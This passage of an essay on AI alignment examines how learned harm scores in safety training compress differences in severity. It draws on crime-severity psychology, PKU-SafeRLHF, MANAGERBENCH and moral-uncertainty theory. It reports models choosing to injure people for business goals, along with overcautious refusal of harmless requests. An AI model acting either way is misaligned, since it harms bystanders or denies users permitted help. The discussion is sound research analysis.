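This seems to conflict with the Jev study, where graded rewards did better than yes/no ones, but the two studies' yes/no rewards treat intermediate cases differently. The constraint reward gave nothing for partial success, while Jev's gave full marks to anything with less than a 50% probability of harm. A 5% cut-off would be closer to the constraint experiment, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

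### Predicting which reward model will work

Shang and colleagues propose a version of ranking accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still gets a reward below the language model's average. A further version gives more weight to responses that the language model is likely to write.

The experiments used four language models, each trained with 13 reward models, and treated another reward model as the "truth". Ignoring the harmless errors usually made a reward model's accuracy a better predictor of how much a language model improved. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and the extra weighting didn't consistently help.

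Their training normalised the rewards in every batch, so wrong units and zero points can't explain much of what accuracy failed to predict, though wrong spacing between rewards might explain some of it. Both versions of accuracy measure only whether the rewards are in the right order, and Shang and colleagues suggest that any such measure is limited because rankings carry only coarse information.

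### When a severity error matters

Neither study measured severity errors, but the rule for logits shows when they would matter. Suppose a model writes the responses in the three-response example equally often, and the reward is one minus the probability of harm. The average reward is 0.42, so both answers lose probability and the refusal gains. If the reward were minus the true severity (0, −1 and −50), the average would be −17, and the partial answer would at first gain almost as fast as the refusal. When the reward measures only harm, the model moves toward refusals in either case, and compression only makes it do so more directly.

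The same error causes a problem when the reward for a response also includes its helpfulness. Dividing the helpfulness scores by 5 and adding them to the probability rewards gives 0.88 for the refusal, 0.67 for the partial answer and 1.12 for the full answer, so the most dangerous response gets the highest reward. The Jev study avoided this by giving no credit for helpfulness on harmful requests, but that requires knowing in advance which requests are harmful.

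An error on a rare response can matter even though it hardly changes the model's probabilities. If one model gives a response of severity 1,000 just 0.1 percentage points more often than another, its average severity is higher by 1, as much as if it gave the partial answer every time instead of refusing. The theory treats such errors as harmless, so rare responses need separate treatment.

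## How people grade the severity of harm

Repairing a compressed harm score requires an independent measure of how harmful each response is. The obvious source is people's judgments, and since the 1920s psychologists have been measuring how serious people think crimes are. Some asked people to pick the worse of two crimes, and others asked them to rate each crime with a number. The two methods usually rank crimes in the same order but give different estimates of how much worse one crime is than another.

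### Choosing the worse of two crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone had 266 students at the University of Chicago compare 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students saw all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious offence in each. He reasoned that if 90% of people think A is worse than B, and only 55% think B is worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C.

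To turn these percentages into distances, he assumed that the same offence seems more serious on some occasions than on others, and that this variation follows a bell curve. The perceived difference between two offences then follows a bell curve too, and the share of people who pick A tells us how many standard deviations separate A from B. A share of 90% corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations and a share of 55% to 0.13, so the first gap is about ten times the second. (The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve, which makes it eleven times.)

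The resulting scale reproduced the students' choices well. It implied that 83% would call seduction a worse offence than forgery, and 82% did, although some other predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

This fit shows that the distances summarise the choices, but the distances needn't match the harm the offences do. Their unit reflects how consistently people choose one item over another, as it does in a learned harm score. Thurstone was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, and he accepted that they might be quite wrong by an objective standard. He also acknowledged a weakness in the method, which treats disagreement among 266 people as if it were one person's changing impressions.

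### Putting a number on each crime

The alternative is magnitude estimation, in which people give each item a number in proportion to how serious it seems. *The National Survey of Crime Severity*, published by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in 1985, used this method in 1977 interviews with 60,000 adults. Interviewers told people that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10, so a crime twice as serious should get 20. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes in the survey. The researchers then rescaled the answers so that stealing one dollar scored 1.

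| Offence | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| Bomb in a public building kills one person | 43.9 |
| Bomb in a public building injures nobody | 24.5 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes the water supply and 20 people die | 39.1 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes the water supply and one person dies | 19.9 |
| Theft of property worth $10,000 from outside a building | 10.9 |
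| Theft of property worth $10 from outside a building | 1.7 |
| A child under 16 skips school | 0.2 |

People generally agreed about the severity of specific crimes, and men and women gave similar scores. But the scores rose much more slowly than the damage. Stealing 1,000 times as much money multiplied the score by 6.4. The first death from a bomb added 19.4 points, while the next nineteen added 28.2 in total, or about 1.5 each.

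One reason is that people were rating the whole crime, including the criminal's intent. An attempted murder in which the gun misfires and the victim escapes unharmed scored 16.4, more than a beating that puts a stranger in hospital (11.8). A scale like this doesn't transfer directly to chatbot responses, where the question is how much damage the text could do.

The survey also produced some odd results. For example, a bomb that injures 20 people scored 30.5, lower than the 33.0 for a bomb that injures one person. The researchers suggest this may be because nobody rated all 204 crimes, so many people saw only one of the two descriptions.

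### A logarithm between the two methods

In 1962, the psychologist Gösta Ekman found that the scale from paired comparisons was roughly the logarithm of the scale from direct estimates. *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige* (Hardin and Birnbaum, 1990) cites several other studies in which the relation curves in the same direction. Ratings on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, also disagree with magnitude estimates, a discrepancy that Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) call a long-standing puzzle.

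If harm scores learned from comparisons followed the same pattern, every doubling of severity would add the same number of points. Taking natural logarithms of the crime scores shows the effect. The step from skipping school to stealing $10 grows from 1.5 to 2.14, while the step from one bomb death to twenty shrinks from 28.2 to 0.50. A model trained on the logarithms would therefore treat the step between the two minor offenses as more than four times as large as the step that adds nineteen deaths.

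There are two competing explanations for the logarithm, and whether this counts as compression depends on which is right. One is that people's impressions vary more for larger quantities. If impressions vary by about 0.2 for a harm of severity 1 and by about 20 for a harm of severity 100, then telling 100 from 200 is as hard as telling 1 from 2. A comparison scale would give both pairs the same gap, compressing the true severities.

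Hardin and Birnbaum defend the other explanation. They think people judge the difference between two items even when asked for a ratio, and then report that difference as a ratio. Since the examples in such studies often double at each step (2, 4, 8), people report equal differences as equal multiples. On this view, the comparison scale measures felt severity correctly, and the magnitude estimates exaggerate the differences. Even then, a developer might not want to weigh helpfulness against felt severity, because felt severity grows so little between one death and twenty.

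The logarithm is only an analogy for learned harm scores. In two pairs of crimes, one score is 1.64 times the other. The first pair is a bomb that kills 20 people and a bomb that kills one. The second is an armed hijacking for ransom (32.7) and the factory whose pollution kills one person (19.9). If the relation were exactly logarithmic, people would be equally likely to pick the higher-scoring crime as the worse one in both pairs. But almost everybody would surely say that killing 20 people is worse than killing one, while many would disagree that the hijacking is worse than the pollution.

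The relation therefore describes a general trend across a mixed list of crimes, and it can fail badly when two items differ in only one obvious respect. Harm scores come from comparing responses to the same prompt, and those responses may often differ in this way. The safe-or-unsafe labels and how the network generalises also affect the scores. To test the analogy, researchers would have to collect magnitude estimates for responses that a cost model has already scored, and plot the estimates against the scores.

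If the analogy held, raising e to the power of each harm score would correct the scale. In the three-response example, this turns −2, 1 and 2 into 0.14, 2.72 and 7.39. The partial answer's harm is then 36% of the way from the refusal's to the full answer's, down from 75%. Its helpfulness is 40% of the way, which is now the larger share, so a fixed weight between 0.64 and 0.77 would select it.

But the true figure is 2%, and to get it we would have to multiply the harm scores by 3.9 before taking the exponential. We can't infer this multiplier from comparisons alone.

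### How much the numbers depend on the question

Direct estimates of the multiplier depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Hardin and Birnbaum had 50 students judge how many times as prestigious one occupation was as another. The largest example ratio in the instructions was 4 for one group and 64 for the other. They encouraged both groups to use any number they liked.

The median student judged a physician 4 times as prestigious as a trash collector in the first group and 64 times as prestigious in the second. The second group's ratios were roughly the cubes of the first group's. An earlier experiment with lifted weights found the same effect. People judged the heavier of the same two weights to be 4, 8 or 32 times as heavy as the lighter one, depending on the examples they were given.

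This was a small study of prestige among students, so the effect on judgments of harm could be smaller. But the instructions in the crime survey also gave examples of crimes two and four times as serious as the bicycle theft. People clearly went beyond these, since the highest score is 360 times the lowest. Still, if we cubed the scores, a bomb that kills 20 people would be as serious as about 76,000 thefts of $10, compared with 42 according to the published scores.

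Ratings on a fixed scale have a different problem, because people adjust the scale to the kind of thing they are rating, just as they call a dog large even though it is small for a mammal. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments in which such ratings made a humiliating prank look at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. A developer who asks one group to grade insults and another to grade weapons advice could similarly find insults rated at least as harmful as weapons advice.

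The order in which people judge acts also affects how severely they grade them. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. Participants readily condemned a worse act more strongly after judging a milder one, but when they judged the worse act first, they often condemned the milder one just as strongly, apparently because they didn't want to seem to excuse it. Raters who see the most dangerous response first may therefore give the others similar grades.

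Defenders of direct estimates point to cases where the ratios hold steady. Hardin and Birnbaum mention that *A metric for the social consensus* (Stevens, 1966) found a ratio of about 30 to 1 between the most extreme items across the studies it reviewed. Other researchers found that people put a physician's prestige at about 1.7 times an engineer's, whether they answered with numbers, the loudness of a sound or the brightness of a light. Hardin and Birnbaum reply that ratios look stable only while researchers keep the range of items and answers the same.

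Some of these problems are fixable. The absurd result about the prank disappeared when people made magnitude estimates against an explicit moral benchmark. In the prestige experiment, changing the examples hardly affected the relative spacing of the occupations once the researchers took logarithms. On a scale from 0 for trash collector to 10 for physician, a nurse scored 6.6 in one group and 6.1 in the other.

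People therefore seem to share a fairly stable order and spacing of harms by severity, but no fixed rule for turning that spacing into ratios. A developer could use these judgments to correct a harm score that gives a slur and a massacre similar scores. But the judgments don't determine how many slurs are as bad as one massacre, so the developer would have to choose that number.

### Three levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

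AI researchers have mostly avoided asking for magnitudes and used a few ordered levels instead. The largest example in this line of work is a dataset from the group behind Safe RLHF, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe. It contains 265,000 question–answer pairs, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity:

- Minor harm has short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
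- Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and either hurts individuals severely or affects groups to a limited extent. Dealing with it takes professionals or the government.
- Severe harm usually targets groups, is widespread and long-lasting, and needs national or international resources.

These definitions grade consequences, which suits a harm score better than grading the seriousness of a crime. They are also coarse. Help with a single murder and help with a burglary would probably both count as moderate, because in each case the harm falls on an individual.

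More than 28 people and an AI system assigned the labels together. Ji and colleagues report that this made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. They also trained a classifier to predict each answer's severity level, and its performance roughly shows how easy the levels are to tell apart.

| Level | Share of answers at this level that the classifier found | Share of its verdicts for this level that matched the label |
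|---|---|---|
| Minor | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 85% | 77% |
| Severe | 64% | 71% |

The classifier separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy, but it missed more than a third of the severe ones. We can't tell how much of this error comes from the classifier and how much from inconsistent labels. The AI system also helped label the answers, which may have made the labels easier for another model to predict.

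Even perfect labels wouldn't show how much worse severe harm is than minor harm. Suppose one model gives ten answers with minor harm, and another gives five with minor harm and one with severe harm. If minor harm counts as 1 and severe harm as 3, the first model does more harm, 10 to 8. If severe harm counts as 100 instead, the second does more, 105 to 10. Both sets of numbers fit the labels equally well. The top level also has no upper limit, so an attack that injures a hundred people and one that kills a million get the same label.

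Ji and colleagues didn't use the severity levels to train their cost model, whose loss again used only rankings and a harmful-or-harmless label. Including the levels would have helped the model separate unsafe answers by severity, whether they responded to the same prompt or to different ones.

### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum's payment data come closest to magnitude estimation for chatbot responses. Five labelers stated how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, for the better response in each pair. They reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so that someone who thinks in hundreds of dollars wouldn't count for more than someone who thinks in cents.

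The amounts look sensible in the examples given. An explanation of common data structures was worth 6.34 units more than a response that was only a spreadsheet error message. The improvement was worth 0.13 units when both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family" and one was more formal.

They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because the amounts cluster more closely around their centre than the model's logistic curve does. This argument is weak because the curve describes the randomness in people's choices within a pair, not how the true differences vary from one pair to another.

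On tests of general quality such as Arena-Hard, models trained on the amounts did better than models trained on choices. That is encouraging, but harm is a harder case because a fixed budget limits how much worse a catastrophe can look than a spelling mistake. It also matters whom the developer asks, since a user who wants a bomb recipe would pay for the dangerous answer, and the people at risk never see it.

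ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses response times to estimate the strength of a preference, instead of asking people for a number. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Because some people are quicker than others, the method compares response times only within groups, such as all the choices by one person. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model so that faster choices get larger score gaps.

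Some evidence suggests this could work for moral judgments. *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude* (2017) reports an experiment in which people compared every pair from a set of 20 violations and picked the more severe one. They decided faster when the two violations were further apart in severity, a "distance effect" also found in judgments of size.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and response times, where they knew the true values. It matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times at random, so the improvement came from the response times.

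The theory behind the method is useful even without response times. Under reasonable assumptions, if people judge which of two gaps is larger for enough pairs of gaps, their judgments determine the scores up to the choice of zero and unit. This gives an interval scale, which is all that subtracting harm from helpfulness requires. In the three-response example, one such comparison would reveal the compression, because the step from the partial answer to the full one is the larger of the two steps in true severity but the smaller in the learned scores.

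Response times are a poor substitute for such judgments, because people can reject an answer quickly over a trivial flaw, such as an obvious spelling mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among annotators as the signal of preference strength in their language-model experiments, but annotators can also agree because of a trivial flaw.

### Whether models' choices follow severity

A language model might respond to the severity of harm even if the scores used to train it measure severity poorly. Researchers can test this by varying the harm and seeing whether the model's choices change. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models the role of a manager who must choose between reaching a business goal and avoiding harm. For example, a method that increases a farm's crop yield might injure some workers. In a control set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable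 objects such as furniture.

To check the scenarios, 25 people rated which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 1 meant the harmful option was much worse and 4 meant neither option was worse. The average was 2.9 when people were at risk and 4.0 when only objects were. Ratings differed by up to 2 points between types of scenario, so Simhi and colleagues moved types with an average above 3.0 into a separate set and used the rest for their main results. The split is coarse because it sorts whole types of scenario rather than individual scenarios, and the 3.0 cutoff is only one point from neutral.

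The table shows how often some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, protected people and how often they protected objects.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Did not choose to damage objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the least willing to harm people, but it was almost as unwilling to damage furniture. GPT-4o distinguished people from objects much more sharply, with a gap of 41 percentage points compared with 9 for Claude, but it still harmed people more than half the time. (The second column includes cases where the model gave no clear answer.) Simhi and colleagues found that the models' own assessments of harm matched people's, so they attribute these results to how models set priorities rather than to a failure to recognise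 harm.

In the scenarios that put people at risk, every model avoided harm more often when it would affect 15% of people rather than 5%. This is evidence that models' choices respond to how many people get hurt. It is less informative about whether they respond to how badly people get hurt, because the physical harms were all minor injuries or temporary illnesses.

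## Can a learned harm score stand for a degree of wrongness?

People who are unsure which moral theory is true need degrees of wrongness to weigh one theory against another, but many theories don't supply them. A cost model gives a number to every response, so a developer might hope to use it as the missing degree of wrongness. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Wrongness comes in degrees.
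2. The degrees are cardinal, so the size of the gap between two wrongs is meaningful.
3. A learned harm score tracks these degrees.
4. The unit of the harm score is comparable with the unit of whatever the developer weighs it against.

The claims about wrongness turn out to be more secure than the claims about the score.

### Degrees of wrongness

Some Stoics thought all moral mistakes were equal. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, they reasoned that someone who makes a small mistake and someone who makes a large one both fail to act correctly. Hurka concedes part of this in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*. Since an act is either permitted or not, one wrong act can't be more wrong than another, but it can be more seriously wrong. Similarly, a person either is or isn't over six feet tall, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who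 is six feet one.

A more serious wrong calls for more guilt and, other things being equal, more blame. Hardly anyone thinks that missing a promised lunch calls for as much guilt as murder, which is a good reason to reject the Stoic view that all wrongs are equally serious.

Hurka explains what makes a wrong serious by starting from W. D. Ross's moral theory, in which people have duties of different strengths that can conflict. Seriousness could be measured by the strength of the duty an act violates, or by that strength minus the strength of any duty the act fulfils. Suppose act A violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while act B violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. Act A is more serious on the first measure (10 to 6), but act B is more serious on the second (5 to 4).

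Hurka favours subtracting the good done from the seriousness of the wrong when the wrong is a failure to do good. If you ought to save ten people from drowning, saving only six to avoid missing a television show is less seriously wrong than saving nobody. For wrongs such as killing, he leans towards a mixture of subtracting and not subtracting. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 20 lives, and a doctor kills one person to save five. Without subtraction, this is as seriously wrong as failing to save 20 people. With subtraction, it is as wrong as failing to save 15, and on an equal mixture, 17.5. Hurka admits that others may not share these intuitions and that subtracting in every case is defensible.

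The choice matters for training because subtracting wrongness from helpfulness can count the same benefit twice. A response with helpfulness 5 and severity 8 should get a combined score of 5 − 8 = −3. If a judge has already subtracted the benefit and reports a wrongness of 3, the combined score is 5 − 3 = 2, and training rewards the response. A developer who weighs wrongness against helpfulness therefore needs a wrongness score that measures the case against a response before its benefits are considered. Safe RLHF's separate rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness are sensible in this respect.

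### Cardinal theories and mere rankings

A theory like Ross's needs to give duties numerical strengths, not just rank them. If an act has a 30% chance of breaking a promise, we have to multiply the strength of the duty to keep it by 0.3, and if several duties count against an act, we have to add their strengths. Hurka thinks people's intuitions supply rough numbers. He argues that the duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise.

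Gambles can make such comparisons exact. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use a version of utilitarianism on which saving one person for certain is as choiceworthy as a 50% chance of saving two. The difference in choiceworthiness between saving nobody and saving one is then equal to the difference between saving one and saving two. In the three-response example, true severities of 0, 1 and 50 mean that giving the partial answer is as bad as a 2% chance of giving the full answer and a 98% chance of refusing. Under the learned harm scores, the chance of giving the full answer would have to be 75% for the two options to be equally bad.

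This method requires a theory to rank gambles consistently, and theories designed to fit common sense often don't. Other theories may contain no information about how much worse one act is than another. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as holding that murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, with no fact about which gap is larger. On Hurka's reading, Kant's theory doesn't even rank wrong acts, because an act is wrong if the principle behind it would contradict itself once everybody followed it, and a principle either contradicts itself or doesn't. A lying promise to have lunch would then be as serious as murder, which Hurka counts against the theory.

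Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, doubts that a rational person could believe a purely ordinal theory. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school. But it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than either donation and the smaller donation only slightly worse than the larger. Carr finds this absurd, and suggests that many theories that look ordinal assign a range of values, much as Chile spans a range of latitudes.

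A range is often enough for a decision, as a later example shows. If a theory is only a ranking, the range has no limits, and the decision rules that Carr surveys exclude very little. Degrees of wrongness are therefore cardinal on some theories, roughly cardinal on others, and perhaps missing on a few.

### Equal harm, unequal wrong

Even a score that measured the severity of harm perfectly would not fully measure wrongness. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its path. Most deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, would say that you may sacrifice your legs but that nobody may push you onto the track, even though the injury is the same. One explanation that Kaczmarek and Lloyd discuss is that you have a right not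 to be harmed, which you waive by consenting.

Harm and wrongness can also differ in chatbot responses. Instructions for a dangerously long fast might do the same physical damage to an adult who chooses to follow them as to a child whose parent imposes them, but the wrong is much greater for the child. Other wrongs involve little or no harm. A chatbot that reveals a secret may wrong the person who confided it, even if that person never finds out or suffers for it.

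Two acts that cause equal losses can also differ in wrongness because of the duties involved. MacAskill and colleagues describe a military commander who considers bombing an enemy hospital to distract enemy troops, which would reduce total deaths. Some moral theories imply that the commander should minimise deaths, while others forbid killing civilians as a means to an end.

Whether intention affects wrongness is more controversial. Hurka notes that, on some views, a bad motive makes a person more blameworthy without making the act more wrong. If intention does affect wrongness, a cost model can infer it only from the conversation.

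A developer could add such considerations to the definition of harm, and Safe RLHF's categories already include privacy violation. But the harm score would then combine injuries with violations of rights, and someone would still have to decide how much each counts. The learned score can also miss wrongness because its unit is the log-odds that people pick one response as worse, which doesn't track how severe the harm is.

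### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

How much the errors matter depends on the rule for making decisions. MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness whenever theories supply cardinal values in comparable units. For each option, multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by your credence in that theory (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1), and add the results:

expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ credence in T × choiceworthiness of A under T

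Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and close relatives score 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which the charity scores 40 and relatives score 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the winner should give to the charity, although the theory that favours the relatives is more likely.

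One argument for the rule is that people already take expected values when they are unsure about ordinary facts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which qualities make something a person, and it would be strange if her decision depended on which it was. Some philosophers reject the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people ought to follow the true moral principles whatever they believe about morality, so nobody needs to average over theories.

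A simpler rule is to act on the theory you think most likely, but its verdict depends on how you divide up theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they learned that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gave each 30%, they would have to switch to the rival, even when both versions of utilitarianism recommend the same act.

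Now suppose a developer has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which only helpfulness matters and 0.2 in one on which only severity matters. Both theories are too crude to be true, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that one point of helpfulness is worth one unit of severity. The expected choiceworthiness of the three responses is:

| Response | With true severity | With learned harm scores |
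|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 |
| Partial answer | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 |
| Full answer | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 |

When the harm scores match true severity, the partial answer comes out best, even though neither theory ranks it first. Weighing theories by their stakes is attractive mainly because it can select such an answer. With the learned scores, the method selects the dangerous answer instead.

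With the learned scores, no credence in the severity theory makes the partial answer best. The full answer is best below 56%, and refusal is best above that. With true severity, the partial answer is best at any credence between about 6% and 67%. The ratio of the two credences acts as a fixed weight on harm, and no fixed weight on the learned scores makes the partial answer best.

### Comparing units across theories

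The calculation treated a point of helpfulness and a unit of severity as equal in value, but nothing in either theory guarantees that they are. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten leaves its ranking of options and gambles unchanged, but gives the theory ten times the influence on the average.

Even theories that look alike can be hard to put on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but the value of saving a life can't serve as a shared unit, because the exchange rate between the theories depends on whose life it is. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, which utilitarianism counts as nine units, and the prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of its length. The drug's prioritarian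 value is √25 − √16, or 1 unit, for a 16-year-old and √73 − √64, or about 0.54 units, for a 64-year-old.

Moral theories can sometimes be compared through a value they share. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person is unsure whether only welfare matters or beauty does too. It is natural to count a unit of welfare equally under both theories. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) argues more generally that comparisons should rest on the content of the theories, including the reasons that explain their values.

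A developer could use this approach by measuring both helpfulness and harm in terms of welfare, such as the time a user saves and the injuries other people suffer. But the learned scores don't measure welfare. Even if the helpfulness and harm scores are both in log-odds, the shared unit means only that a 2-point gap predicts the same level of agreement in both rankings. If 88% of people find one answer clearer than another, and 88% also find it more dangerous, the gain in clarity isn't necessarily worth the danger.

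### Giving each theory an equal say

When moral theories have cardinal values but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving equally credible theories equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed making the gap between the best and worst options equal across theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that this can give far too much influence to a theory that sorts acts into only two groups. Suppose Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and the rest to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If Lockhart's method covers all possible options, it treats a lie under the first theory as equal to that outcome under the second. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer who asks where her family is.

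MacAskill and colleagues instead give every theory the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For each theory, they subtract the mean value of the options from each option's value and divide by the standard deviation. A theory has no influence if it gives every option the same value, so they measure its influence by how far it is from doing so. If a theory's values are the coordinates of a point, this is the distance to the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal standard deviations have equal influence. A second argument, based on how much a small increase in credence can change the decision, leads to the same rule.

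The table applies variance normalization to the three responses, with severity and harm scores reversed so that higher is better.

| Response | Helpfulness | True severity | Learned harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1.14 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Partial answer | −0.16 | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Full answer | 1.30 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

Training methods that normalise each reward separately do the same calculation, so here they also correct the zero point and the unit but not compression. In the last column, the partial answer is still 75% of the way from the refusal to the full answer, instead of 2%. With the learned scores, the best option therefore switches directly from the full answer to refusal as credence in the severity theory passes about 51%.

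The method also removes information that the developer may want to keep. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the full answer wins even with true severity, averaging 0.76 against the partial answer's 0.01. Under the severity theory, the choice is a matter of life and death, but the method scales those stakes down to match the helpfulness theory's. The partial answer wins only if credence in the severity theory is at least 41%. MacAskill and colleagues intend the method for theories whose stakes can't be compared. If theories are comparable and a situation has low stakes under one and high stakes under another, they think the numbers should reflect that difference.

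Normalizing over all possible options, instead of only the three available, would let some choices have higher stakes than others. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the variance then depends on how much weight each option gets, and that there is no obvious way to choose the weights. A chatbot's developer could weight each request by how often users make it. But if more people then asked for soup recipes, a larger share of responses would be harmless, which would reduce the variance of severity and give the severity theory more influence.

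### Voting by rank

A developer who distrusts the spacing of the scores could use only their order. For moral theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. Under each theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The option's total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

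Their example is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot after an acquittal. The judge can convict, order a retrial or acquit, and has credence in three theories:

| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Following the most likely theory would mean convicting an innocent person. Under the Borda rule, the retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so the rule favours the retrial, which does fairly well under every theory.

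The Borda rule uses only the order of the responses, so compressing the harm scores does not affect it. For the same reason, true severity matters only if it changes the order. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, refusal scores −1.2, the partial answer 0 and the full answer 1.2, and with the same order the full answer would still win even if it could kill a million people. MacAskill and colleagues themselves reject the rule for theories that supply meaningful differences.

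The result can also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the model also drafts four clumsy partial answers, each slightly less helpful and slightly more harmful than the original. Both theories rank these drafts below the original, so each draft gives it another option to beat. The original partial answer then scores 4 and the full answer 3.6, so the partial answer wins. A choice between safe and dangerous answers shouldn't depend on how many bad drafts the model wrote.

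### Constraints outside the trade

Another way to avoid degrees of wrongness is to forbid some responses no matter how helpful they are. Under the strictest version, a model chooses the response least likely to violate a constraint and considers helpfulness only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this implausibly fanatical. Almost any chemistry lesson has a tiny chance of helping someone poison another person, so a model that followed this rule would rarely teach chemistry.

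A milder version caps the value of everything else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough lives could justify a risk of up to 10%. If helpfulness could be worth at most 5 and a violation had a value of −50, the highest justifiable risk would also be 10%. The developer would need only the probability that a response violates the constraint, which a calibrated classifier might provide.

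This works well for a few kinds of clearly dangerous response. But someone has to decide what counts as a violation, and a misplaced boundary can let a catastrophic answer through or block a harmless one. A single penalty of 50 also treats all violations alike. To allow less risk of mass murder than of burglary, the developer would have to give them different penalties, and so would still need degrees of wrongness.

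### Scores as evidence

A harm score can be useful without being a degree of wrongness, in the way that a cough is evidence of pneumonia but doesn't measure how bad the pneumonia is. Carr favours a rule that fits this use. Where λ stands for each possible value of an option's true choiceworthiness, the rule is:

expected choiceworthiness = Σ credence that the true value is λ × λ

Suppose reviewers grade a sample of responses with harm scores near 2 and find that 70% have a severity of 1 and 30% have a severity of 50. The expected severity of a new response with that score is 15.7. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two theories, the full answer's expected choiceworthiness is 4 − 0.2 × 15.7, or 0.86. If the partial answer's severity is known to be 1, its expected choiceworthiness is still 1.4, which is higher than the full answer's.

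Keeping the whole range of possible severities matters because a developer who used only the most common severity in the sample, 1, would rate the full answer 3.8 and choose it. Although a score of 2 measures severity poorly here, it is still a good reason to take a 30% chance of severe harm seriously.

The drawback is that someone has to grade the sample with numbers whose ratios are meaningful, and the ratios people give change with the examples they see. The sample also has to resemble the responses the developer will score. If severely harmful responses are rare, the sample may contain none.

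### The case for rough numbers

The best defence of imperfect scores is that a developer can't avoid weighing helpfulness against harm. A model that answers some risky questions and refuses others makes that trade-off even if nobody writes it down. Rough numbers at least let people inspect and correct it. Ignoring the stakes could be worse, since acting on the more likely of the two theories would mean giving the full answer every time.

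Rough numbers may also be good enough. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the partial answer is better than the full one whenever the full answer's severity is above 13. A developer who knows only that the severity is between 20 and 1,000 can still make the right choice, so ranges like Carr's are often sufficient. The exchange rate doesn't need to be exact either. With true severity, the partial answer is still better at any rate from about a quarter of a point of helpfulness per unit of severity to 8 points.

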